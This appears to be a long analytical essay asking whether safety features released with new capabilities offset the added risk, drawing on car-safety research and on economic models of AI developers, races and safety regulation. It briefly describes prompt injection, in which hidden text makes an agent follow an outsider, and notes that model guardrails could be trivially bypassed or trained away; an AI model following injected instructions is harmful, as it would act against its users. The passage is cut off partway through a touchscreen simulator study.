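# Do safety features bundled with new capabilities offset the risks those capabilities add?

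## What counts as offsetting an added risk

Manufacturers often add a new hazard and a new protection to a product in the same release. A new car model may replace its dashboard knobs and switches with a large touchscreen, which draws the driver's eyes away from the road. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, quotes Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests and rates new cars, as saying that almost every carmaker is moving key controls onto a central screen. The same new model may also gain automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react to an imminent collision. Whether the car is safer than its predecessor depends on the combined effect of the two changes.

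The same question arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other programs. Letting an agent read web pages and act on them makes it far more useful, but also exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides text in a page or file to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. The developer may therefore release web access with a filter that looks for such text and blocks it. How much harm an attack can do if the filter misses it depends on what else the agent can access. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that an agent with a human user's level of control can delete files, impersonate people on social media or spend from a stored credit card without setting off any warning system.

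A *bundle* is a new capability and one or more safety features that arrive in the same product or release. The *added hazard* is the extra risk the capability brings before any safeguard acts. A *paired safeguard* is any safety feature in the bundle, whether or not it acts on that hazard. For example, the injection filter exists only because of the added hazard. Emergency braking does nothing about the screen itself but acts on collisions with anything in front of the car, only some of which happen because the driver glanced at the map.

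Carmakers sell two kinds of driver assistance, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other. A *crash avoidance feature*, such as automatic emergency braking, warns or intervenes only when a crash is likely. *Partial automation* steers and controls speed continuously while the driver must keep supervising, which makes it at least as much a new capability as a safeguard. For AI models, the main published evidence at launch is the *system card*, the developer's report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

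### A formula for the net effect

Risk here means expected harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a set period. The calculation multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it does, then adds up the results. *CENTRY* notes that a model's risk can therefore change with the conditions in which it is deployed.

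The *net effect* of a bundle is total harm with the bundle compared with total harm under a stated alternative. Taking the older product as the alternative, and setting its harm at 1, the ratio is

R = (1 + g)(1 + a)(1 − c·s·(1 − b))

where

- **a** is the added hazard, as a fraction of the older product's harm per use;
- **s** is the *engineering effect*, the fraction by which the safeguard would cut the harm it acts on if nobody changed their behaviour;
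- **c** is *coverage*, the share of the product's total harm on which the safeguard acts;
- **b** is the *offset fraction*, the share of the engineering effect that changed behaviour gives back;
- **g** is the growth in *exposure*, meaning how much people use the product, how many of them do, and for what tasks.

Suppose a new capability raises the harm per use from 1 to 1 + a. The safeguard removes a fraction s of the harm it covers, minus any reduction that people cancel by taking more risk. Multiplying the remaining harm per use by the factor by which use grows gives R, the total harm relative to its level before the bundle. The bundle reduces total harm when R is below 1.

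Suppose, using invented numbers, that the screen adds 15% to the harm per mile (a = 0.15) and braking would cut harm by 30% (s = 0.30), but drivers offset a quarter of that reduction (b = 0.25). Suppose also that braking acts on all the harm the car does (c = 1) and people drive no more than before (g = 0). Braking then removes 22.5% of the harm, and R is 1.15 × 0.775, or about 0.89, so the bundle reduces harm by about 11%.

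If use then grows by 20% and nothing else changes, R becomes 1.07. Each mile is still 11% safer than it was in the old car, but total harm is 7% higher. Both figures are correct, and people who cite one against the other are often answering different questions, since a buyer wants to know the harm per mile and a hospital wants to know the total. Growth needs its own term because the added safety may contribute to it, as when a maker responds to a safer product by selling it for more uses. R counts only harm, so it leaves out any benefit from the extra use. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of powerful general-purpose AI models can sign, treats exposure in a similar way. It lists risks that grow with a model's reach, and it names the number of business users and end users as a source of risk.

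Coverage can also reverse the result. If braking acts on only half of the car's total harm and use does not grow, R is 1.02. The original 0.89 left a smaller margin than it seemed to, because growth in use of a little over 12% would eliminate the gain, as would coverage below about 58%. By contrast, drivers' own behaviour would have to undo about 57% of the protection to eliminate the gain.

The formula also puts a ceiling on narrow safeguards. Suppose the injection filter acts on nothing except the hazard that web access created. That hazard makes up a/(1 + a) of the agent's total harm, or 13% if a is again 0.15. Even a perfect filter, with s = 1 and b = 0, then gives

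R = (1 + a)(1 − a/(1 + a)) = 1.

If use stays the same, such a filter can at best return the agent's risk to its level before the agent had web access. With the engineering effect and offset fraction from the car example, R is 1.12. A bundle leaves people safer than before only if its safeguard reduces harm that already existed, as emergency braking does. A filter for a brand-new attack doesn't reduce any existing harm.

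### Compared with what?

A bundle can only be safer than some alternative, and arguments about bundles tend to switch between three alternatives. In the invented example with no growth in use, each comparison leads to a different conclusion.

| The bundle compared with | What the comparison measures | Harm ratio (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| The same product without the safeguard | Whether the safeguard works | 0.78 |
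| The older product | Whether people are safer than before | 0.89 |
| The older product with the safeguard added | What the capability costs in safety | 1.15 |

Measuring the new product's risk with and without the safeguard is the easiest test to run and the natural one for a developer before launch. But both versions have the new capability, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk that capability adds. A filter can greatly reduce risk in this test even though the agent, with the filter on, is more dangerous than last year's.

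If the safeguard is added to the older product too, and covers the same share of harm in both products, the safeguard cancels instead and leaves only 1 + a. Any capability that adds a hazard will fail this test, but the test is still useful for showing whether people needed the capability to get the protection. If they did, the older product with the safeguard was never a real option, and the fair comparison is with the older product as it was. If they did not, the safeguard is no argument for the capability, which has to be justified by its other benefits.

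Automatic emergency braking is a clear case of a safety feature that does not need the touchscreen climate controls it is sold with. The AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* describes a system that uses sensors to detect an imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver has not. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has ordered manufacturers to make the feature standard on all passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029, and projects that this will save at least 360 lives a year. The rule faces a lawsuit and a government review, but the deadline remains in place, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a 2026 account by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

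Rear cameras are a less clear case. When NHTSA (2010) proposed that drivers must be able to see the area immediately behind a reversing vehicle, it judged that only a rear camera with a display inside the vehicle could comply in the near term. The protection does depend on a screen, but not on a large one or one that replaces the switches. Safety+Health's *New passenger cars, other vehicles must have rear visibility systems by 2018* reports that the final rule let manufacturers show the image in the rearview mirror. An existing screen does lower the price. Gardner Web's *U.S. Mandates Rearview Cameras* gives the regulator's estimate as about $45 for a vehicle that already had a suitable display and $142 for one that had to add it. A fair account would therefore credit the capability with making the protection $97 cheaper, but not with making it possible.

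For the agent, the older product with the safeguard added barely differs from the older product without it, because a web-page filter has no effect on an agent that cannot read web pages.

People assessing AI risk must also choose whether the baseline includes any AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from "baseline risk", the risk when nobody uses a language model, and then estimates "marginal risk", the amount that language models add. That works for crimes people already commit, such as hacking, but according to the method's description, scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

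In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful, but warn that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. For example, if each release were allowed to add 5% to the risk of its predecessor (an invented figure), ten releases would add 63%, though no single increase would look alarming. Raman and colleagues are strictest about open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw one after release.

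Some rule-makers instead limit how much a safety feature can offset an added risk. Under the ratings that Euro NCAP (2025) announced for 2026, a car is scored separately on four stages of safety and must reach a minimum in each. The layout of its controls counts towards "Safe Driving" and its emergency braking towards "Crash Avoidance", so excellent braking cannot fully make up for a poor "Safe Driving" score. In practice, this limit is weak. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives vehicle controls 5 of the 30 points for driver engagement. To earn all 5, a car needs physical controls for functions such as the horn, indicators and hazard lights, but the temperature setting can be on a touchscreen and seat heating can be up to two steps into a menu.

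The EU code is stricter. It reduces a developer's duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on benchmarks than the old one, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A much more capable model with much better filters therefore does not qualify, even if the filters offset the added risk, and its developer must do the full risk assessment.

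### When protection changes behaviour

The offset fraction b represents *risk compensation*, also known as the Peltzman effect or offsetting behaviour, in which people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund describes the hypothesis as people "using up" the additional safety through riskier actions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI and warns that safety features can lead operators to behave less safely. For example, a user who trusts the injection filter may stop reading what the agent proposes to do.

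Traffic research has a standard way of writing this down. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, relates the safety change that actually occurs to the one engineers would expect if road users behaved exactly as before:

ΔS(actual) = (1 + f) × ΔS(engineering)

The feedback parameter f is the offset fraction with its sign reversed (f = −b). If f is 0, users do not respond and the safeguard delivers its full engineering effect. If f is between 0 and −1, their response cancels part of that effect, and at −1 it cancels all of it.

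Evans's parameter can also fall below −1 or rise above 0, which is the main reason to consider his version. Below −1, the safety measure does harm. One five-year study that Evans cites compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones and found that drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Above 0, people become more careful, as might happen if fastening a seat belt reminds a driver that crashes occur. Evans therefore objects to the term "risk compensation", because it names a mechanism before anyone has shown one, and prefers "human behavior feedback".

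An experiment by Evans and Herman roughly illustrates an intermediate value of b. Drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car in a vehicle whose acceleration the experimenters could restrict. Full acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about 74% of the extra margin. That is a share of time rather than of crashes, so it would be rash to use 0.74 as b in the formula.

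No one can determine b from a design. Evans holds that f can be estimated only by observing what happens after a measure is in place, and that this is usually very difficult. From experience, he adds that drivers tend to respond to changes they can readily feel, such as better brakes, while no change invisible to road users has produced a measurable response. Emergency braking that activates only when a crash is imminent should be closer to an invisible change, if drivers don't come to rely on it. In an anecdote, Evans says he faced his greatest risk of a rear-end collision as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake designed to prevent such collisions.

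People also adjust to added danger. Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation* discusses how road users slow down or pay more attention when they face a risk, and the formula has no separate term for this. Evans's equation allows for it, because the engineering change can be negative. In his data, a driver in a collision between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed as one in a collision between two large cars. Yet small cars hitting each other produced 30% fewer casualties, relative to the number of cars registered and after correction for drivers' ages, because such collisions were much rarer. The added hazard a should therefore be measured in people who are free to adapt. A figure for the screen that assumes drivers keep their usual speed while using it could be too high.

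### What the ratio leaves out

R treats harm as one quantity, so someone has to choose the unit. That choice affects how much antilock brakes, which stop the wheels locking under hard braking, appear to improve safety. Evans reports a forecast that fitting them to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them, some types of crash became rarer and others more common, and the total did not change. Measured by the number of crashes, changes in driving cancelled the whole benefit. But the crashes that the brakes seemed to induce were less severe than those they prevented, so measured by harm done, the offset was only partial. The possible units differ more for AI. Raman and colleagues observe that the appetite for risk may differ a good deal depending on whether one measures lives lost or quality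 of life.

Rare catastrophes pose a different problem because they are usually missing from the data used to estimate R, although an expected value in principle includes them. In another invented example, a bundle's safeguard prevents 100 units of harm every year, while its capability carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that does 200,000 units of harm. The expected harm from the accident is 200 units a year, twice what the safeguard prevents. After ten years there is still a 99% chance that the accident has not happened and the records show only the benefit. The EU code describes systemic risks of this kind, in which a few actors or events do disproportionate damage, sometimes irreversibly.

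For harms of that order, Raman and colleagues reject any trade-off against benefits. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's guardrails because, as of early 2025, users could trivially bypass virtually all of them or remove them by further training. In the formula, that means setting s to zero for the worst outcomes and assessing a alone.

A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of software that recognises objects more reliably. The operator sees fewer misclassifications as a safety improvement, but the same accuracy makes surveillance more effective, at the expense of the people being watched. Cars can shift harm in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the harm a car does falls on its occupants and 20% on people outside it. A bundle that cuts the harm to occupants by a quarter and raises the harm to outsiders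 by half has an R of 0.90. Only a separate R for each group would show that the people outside, who unlike the occupants didn't choose the car, are worse off.

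## Models of how safeguards change what people build and use

The best-known theory of risk compensation predicts that car safeguards can shift harm from the people they protect to people outside the car. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage more reckless driving because they make a crash less likely to hurt the driver, as he recalls in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. In his model, drivers weigh the benefits of speed, mainly time that could go into earning money, against the added risk of a crash, so they drive faster when a crash would hurt them less. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, he concluded that there would be more crashes overall, with the extra injuries falling on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Other researchers dispute his death statistics, but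 the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

That reasoning does not determine the size of the response, so the offset fraction b from the previous section could take almost any value. A driver who has little use for an extra five minutes will keep most of the protection, while one who is late for work may drive fast enough to cancel all of it.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, which he called *risk homeostasis*. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* describes it as a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the level they are comfortable with, and adjust their driving until the two match. *An Innovative Approach to Surveying the Geometry of Visibility Triangles* reports Wilde's position that accident losses therefore stay the same over time unless something changes the level of risk people are comfortable with. If he is right, b would be 1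 for any safeguard that people notice and judge correctly.

People often confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes them. Risk compensation is a pattern in behaviour, whatever its cause, and risk homeostasis is a proposed psychological mechanism behind that pattern. The mechanism concerns perceived risk, which may have little to do with the real probability of harm. So a finding that people compensate doesn't show that they keep perceived risk at a set level. Even a finding that risk stayed constant wouldn't show this, because a person who simply weighs benefits against drawbacks can produce the same result.

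### A developer who chooses how far to go

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) shows how safety measures can lead AI developers, like drivers, to take more risks. In one of his examples, training on human feedback makes a model more reliable, which may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would.

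In the model, people outside the company first do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. (Trammell's capitals are unrelated to the small c and s of the earlier formula.) The system either causes a catastrophe, which the developer values at 0, or turns out safe, which it values at C + k. The constant k is what life without AI is worth compared with the catastrophe. The probability of survival is

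P = exp(−C/S)

so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. The developer picks C to maximise its expected utility:

P × (C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Consider a small increase in C. It raises the payoff from success by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit, and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal:

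1/(C + k) = 1/S, which gives C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer doesn't deploy at all and C is 0. Otherwise, putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, meaning that life without AI is better than catastrophe, k/S shrinks as safety work grows, and survival becomes less likely. The table shows this for k = 1. Its last two columns also cap C at 3, for reasons explained below.

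| Safety work S | C, no ceiling | P, no ceiling | C, ceiling of 3 | P, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

If the developer kept capability at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead, the developer triples capability, and the chance rises to 53%. The offset fraction is about 1.8 because the added capability cancels the entire 17-point reduction and leaves the risk 14 points higher than it was at the start.

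The developer's choice is rational by its own values. Its expected utility rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, because it gets more capability in exchange for the extra danger. For someone who valued life without AI at 5 rather than 1, expected utility would fall from 5 to 3.6 and then recover only slightly, to 3.8. Whether the added safety work was good therefore depends on whose k one uses, even when everybody agrees on the probabilities.

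Trammell explains the result by treating safety work as a cut in the price of capability, since doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same probability of survival. Capability is like carrots and survival like potatoes. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may replace some potatoes with carrots or use the savings to buy more potatoes, depending on how well one can replace the other. At k = 0 the two effects cancel, and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. This looks just like risk homeostasis, although the developer has no target level of risk. Safety work raises the odds of survival only when k is negative, which means the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

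The developer might also be wrong about the odds. If it always overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two, it sets C at 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, survival falls from 61% to 22%. The misjudgement makes every outcome worse, and for positive k, more safety work still lowers survival.

### Why the result depends on restraint

The pessimistic version of the model assumes that more capability always brings more utility. Trammell considers this unrealistic because building and deploying more capability eventually costs more than it brings in. With capability capped at 3, the developer reaches the cap at S = 4 and can't respond to further safety work by adding capability. All safety work beyond that point raises the chance of survival, so the survival curve is U-shaped, climbing back to 69% at S = 8.

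He thinks aviation followed such a curve. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the probability of a crash per flight. Even the most reckless flying would offer passengers only a slightly cheaper ticket and a few saved minutes, so there was little reason to trade that safety away. The first half of this example concerns the number of crashes, though, which rose because people started to fly, while the second concerns the risk of each flight. If the two measures are separated, early safety work mostly increased exposure.

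Whether safety features offset the added risk depends on how far safety concerns hold capability below the level people would otherwise choose. Trammell's example of a large gap is heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its danger deters people from using it. He expects that if heroin were made as safe as alcohol, it would eventually be more widely used and kill more people.

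Trammell admits that the sharp corner at the ceiling is an artefact. He expects that making an aeroplane safer would make pilots at least a little more careless, however safe it already was. He also thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice, in part because it takes time. The probability of an accident is lower until the developer responds to the safety work. The delay also makes the response hard to see, because a researcher whose safety paper had no visible effect on the pace of development last month has learned very little about its effect over five years.

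In the main reply to Trammell's post, a commenter pointed out that safety work can backfire only if developers are showing "meaningful restraint", and didn't think they were. If the world is already developing AI almost as fast as it can, safety work can't speed it up much, so it reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed that this was the situation at the time. He hadn't claimed that the effect was large for AI, and he guessed that restraint was slight but had a good chance of growing once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Some developers have since begun to hold models back over safety concerns, so the condition for safety work to backfire may be starting to apply.

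The same reader argued that much of what people call safety work helps developers agree on how dangerous a system is, which makes it less likely that the one developer who underestimates the danger will press ahead. This point holds even if restraint grows, and Trammell accepted it. Work that corrects an underestimate of the risk doesn't make a given level of capability safer, and in his model it leads the developer to choose less capability. He also suggests pairing safety work with a cap on capability, or focusing it on the system a developer was going to deploy anyway, as long as this doesn't also make the more dangerous system it was holding back much safer.

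A safety feature bundled with a new capability can encourage developers to build riskier products if the feature would also work on those products. For example, a prompt injection filter that works only on today's agent gives the developer little reason to build a riskier agent, but a filter that would work just as well on an agent with access to users' bank accounts makes granting that access more attractive.

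### Adding competitors

Whereas Trammell models a developer with no rivals, the safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, includes several competing developers. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents the model through an interactive tool. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Some years later, the deployed systems are as risky as before, and the puzzle is to explain why.

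The model centers on a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough lifts the curve, so a company can build a safer system with the same performance. But it can also give up the extra safety for performance that helps it beat its rivals. Its rivals have the same incentive, and together the companies can trade away the entire safety gain.

As in Trammell's model, there is a limit to how far companies offset safety improvements by pursuing more performance. Companies that care little about safety may already be at a *performance boundary*, where further performance is prohibitively expensive, so any safety improvement reduces risk. This implies, oddly, that safety breakthroughs help most when companies are reckless. Companies that are already fairly careful can still increase performance in response, so only large safety improvements are guaranteed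 to reduce risk.

The two models disagree about how likely compensation is to be more than complete. Trammell expects it whenever k is positive and capability is far below its ceiling. Modeling Cooperation considers it an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell's formula assumes the first condition. He argues for a weaker claim, that safety work must on average help more at higher capability, because a system with no dangerous capability is safe whatever anyone does. That seems right, but it doesn't mean a safeguard will work equally well at every level, and many won't.

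Some evidence suggests that competition pushes people in the direction these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a laboratory game about an AI race, participants who were behind chose the "Unsafe" option more often than those who were ahead. This finding does not show how players respond when they are given a better safeguard.

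Gan (2026) quantifies the response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies race through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. In the baseline, each company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

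Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so b is about 0.3 and safety work still helps.

Making safety research less productive also speeds up the race. When it is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 89%. Slowing down is only worthwhile if the companies learn something about safety in the extra months. They have little reason to slow down if they would learn very little, but when they learn a lot, less danger remains for extra months to remove. So whether more productive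 safety research makes developers bolder depends on how productive it already was.

The 0.3 is only an illustration. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend 50% on research. The model also holds each company's own safety spending fixed, which excludes the obvious possibility that companies would change it in response.

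Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result in a model with two firms. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises steadily. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above that threshold, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. Each firm can see the other's progress and can pause at any time. Depending on the model's parameters, the firms may both race, or both "pace", keeping level with the threshold once they reach it. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace can then advance faster and so give up less by waiting.

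These firms build more capable systems when safety improves, but they don't take on more risk. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop. A higher chance of disaster at a given gap also favours pacing, which implies that a safeguard that only lowers that chance could tip the firms towards racing.

Competition might also do damage even if no company changes its attitude to risk. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that when safeguards are optional, careful developers adopt them and slow down, while reckless developers skip them and take the lead. The post calls the premise that caution slows a developer down "perhaps the weakest" in its argument, and that premise would fail for a safeguard that customers want to pay for.

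### When a safety rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a legal minimum for safety, like voluntary safeguards, can make matters worse. Unlike in risk compensation, nobody builds anything more capable. Instead, one party leaves its safety work to another, which economists call crowding out.

In one model, two companies develop a product one after the other. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it, say for medical screening, and can make it safer. They share revenue that rises with the final level of safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a total of 0.5.

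Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to stay in business. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and final safety drops to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by nearly a quarter.

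Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists however the companies split the revenue, unless one company takes all of it. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. They also find that rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without rules, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

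The result seems fragile. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells to several competing firms, with accidents becoming rarer as the companies gather more safety training data. In this model, minimum standards for either side raise investment in safety instead of backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of competition among the specialists. But strict rules cut profits in Tsoy's model and might drive the developer out of the market. The model also covers only everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

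### The climber and the chalk

In all these models somebody responds to a safeguard by choosing differently. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, offer an argument that needs no such choice. You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall and will only let her climb higher first, so you shouldn't give it to her. (Anthropic has used a related comparison, with a skilled mountain guide who takes clients on harder climbs.)

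For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will occur. The three philosophers have in mind an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* A first failure should be expected to leave the world worse off if the AI involved is more powerful.
3. *Comparison.* You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
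4. *Common decency.* If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

If these premises are true, nobody should provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because a lock, for example, doesn't help to make burglars more dangerous.

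The conclusion depends mostly on the first two premises, and invented numbers can illustrate how much. Suppose a failure in year 1 does 1 unit of harm, a failure in year 2 does 2 units, and so on, and a safeguard halves the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 10%.

| What one counts | Expected harm without the safeguard | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| The first failure, however late it comes | 5 | 10 |
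| The first failure, if the danger ends after ten years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Every failure over ten years | 11 | 5.5 |

The top row shows the climb to Armageddon, in which the safeguard doubles the average wait for the first failure and therefore doubles the harm. In the middle row, failure is no longer certain because development may stop or become reliably safe before anything goes wrong, and the safeguard slightly reduces expected harm. But if the danger lasts thirteen years instead of ten, the safeguard slightly increases expected harm.

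The bottom row drops the second premise, so development continues after each failure. Delaying the first failure then no longer makes the outcome worse, and the safeguard halves the total. The argument therefore depends on whether the first failure ends development. A climber who breaks a few bones goes home, but it is much less clear that a disaster that killed 10,000 people would end the development of more powerful AI. If it wouldn't, withholding the safeguard, like withholding the climber's chalk, just adds an early disaster to the later ones.

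Cappelen and colleagues consider three families of reply. One, which they call Optimism, denies that failure is certain. They answer that making failures rarer isn't enough, because it only postpones the first one. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and institutions, and because near-perfect safety takes a precision that causing damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later that happened, the worse it would be. These are reasons for doubt, but the first premise requires failure to be certain, or close to it. Even a ten per cent chance of getting through the dangerous period unharmed would have to be included in the calculation.

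Holism means considering what happens after the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously still do it. They class this as an objection to the comparison premise, although it seems to me a bigger problem for the second premise. They respond that nobody can be sure the later attacks will come, and that apparent safety could bring the final disaster forward by attracting investment, but they grant that such cases are complicated. Other holists hope that a larger failure would teach people more, or that AI's benefits would outweigh a catastrophe. Their reply to the hope for lessons is that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, but the village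 example shows why that doesn't settle the matter.

Mitigation means expecting failures and limiting the harm they do, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues expect nets to fail for the same reasons as other safeguards, and add that some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone. But they make the significant concession that climbing "could be a great idea" if the helper fixes handles to the rock. The handles make a fall less likely, so she climbs higher, but she can also grab one on the way down. The expected injury may therefore be smaller even from a greater height.

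Many real safeguards limit the harm when something goes wrong, rather than only making failure less likely. Automatic emergency braking that fails to prevent a collision still lowers the speed of impact. A spending limit on an AI agent works whether or not the prompt-injection filter catches an attack, whereas the filter does nothing once an attack gets past it.

### What would settle it

Together, these models allow almost any value of b. It is about 0.3 for Gan's racing companies, exactly 1 for Wilde's drivers and 1.8 at one point on Trammell's curve, and it drops to 0 once Trammell's developer reaches the ceiling. These results refute the common assumption that sensible people never give back more protection than they gain. They can't show which value applies to a particular bundle, because small changes in the assumptions, such as the shape of a cost curve, reverse some of them.

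The missing inputs are also not something anyone can simply look up. Trammell's S has no unit, and a developer's k depends on its private preferences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and relied instead on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The models are more useful for deciding what to observe: whether a product's makers or users were holding back out of caution, whether the safeguard would still work on a riskier version, and what the makers or users did once they had the safeguard. Such behavior is much easier to observe in drivers than in AI developers.

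## Driving tests of dashboard screens

A dashboard screen adds risk mainly because drivers have to look at it. They can find a knob by feel, but not a button on flat glass. Researchers can use a simulator or a closed track to measure how much the extra looking impairs driving, which is the closest anyone comes to observing the added hazard *a* by itself.

### In the simulator

Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 16 people in a driving simulator for *Touchscreens in Motion*, a University of Washington and Toyota Research Institute project. The drivers were 26 years old on average and had about six years' experience, though some drove less than once a month. They followed a fixed route around a simulated town with no other cars or pedestrians.

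A 12.4-inch tablet to the right of the steering wheel showed a ring of circles 7 to 10 millimetres wide. Each time the driver tapped the lit circle, another lit up across the ring. In some runs the drivers also did a memory task, which stood in for the mental effort of traffic or a conversation. They heard a number every 2.5 seconds and, in the hardest version, had to repeat the one from two numbers earlier.

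Using the screen made people steer less accurately. The paper's headline figure is a 41.9% rise in *lateral deviation*, the distance between the middle of the car and the centreline. In its detailed results, however, the average rose by 14%, from 35.5 to 40.6 centimetres. The 41.9% matches the rise in the standard deviation, which measures how much the drivers differed from one another and went from 8.6 to 12.2 centimetres. So the average driver strayed five centimetres further, and some probably strayed a good deal more. According to the University of Washington press release, people drifted "42% more often", but the paper reports how far they drifted, not how often. Use of the accelerator did not change measurably.

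The team also measured how well people could use the screen. Each target has a difficulty in bits, which rises with its distance from the finger and falls with its width:

difficulty = log₂(distance / width + 1)

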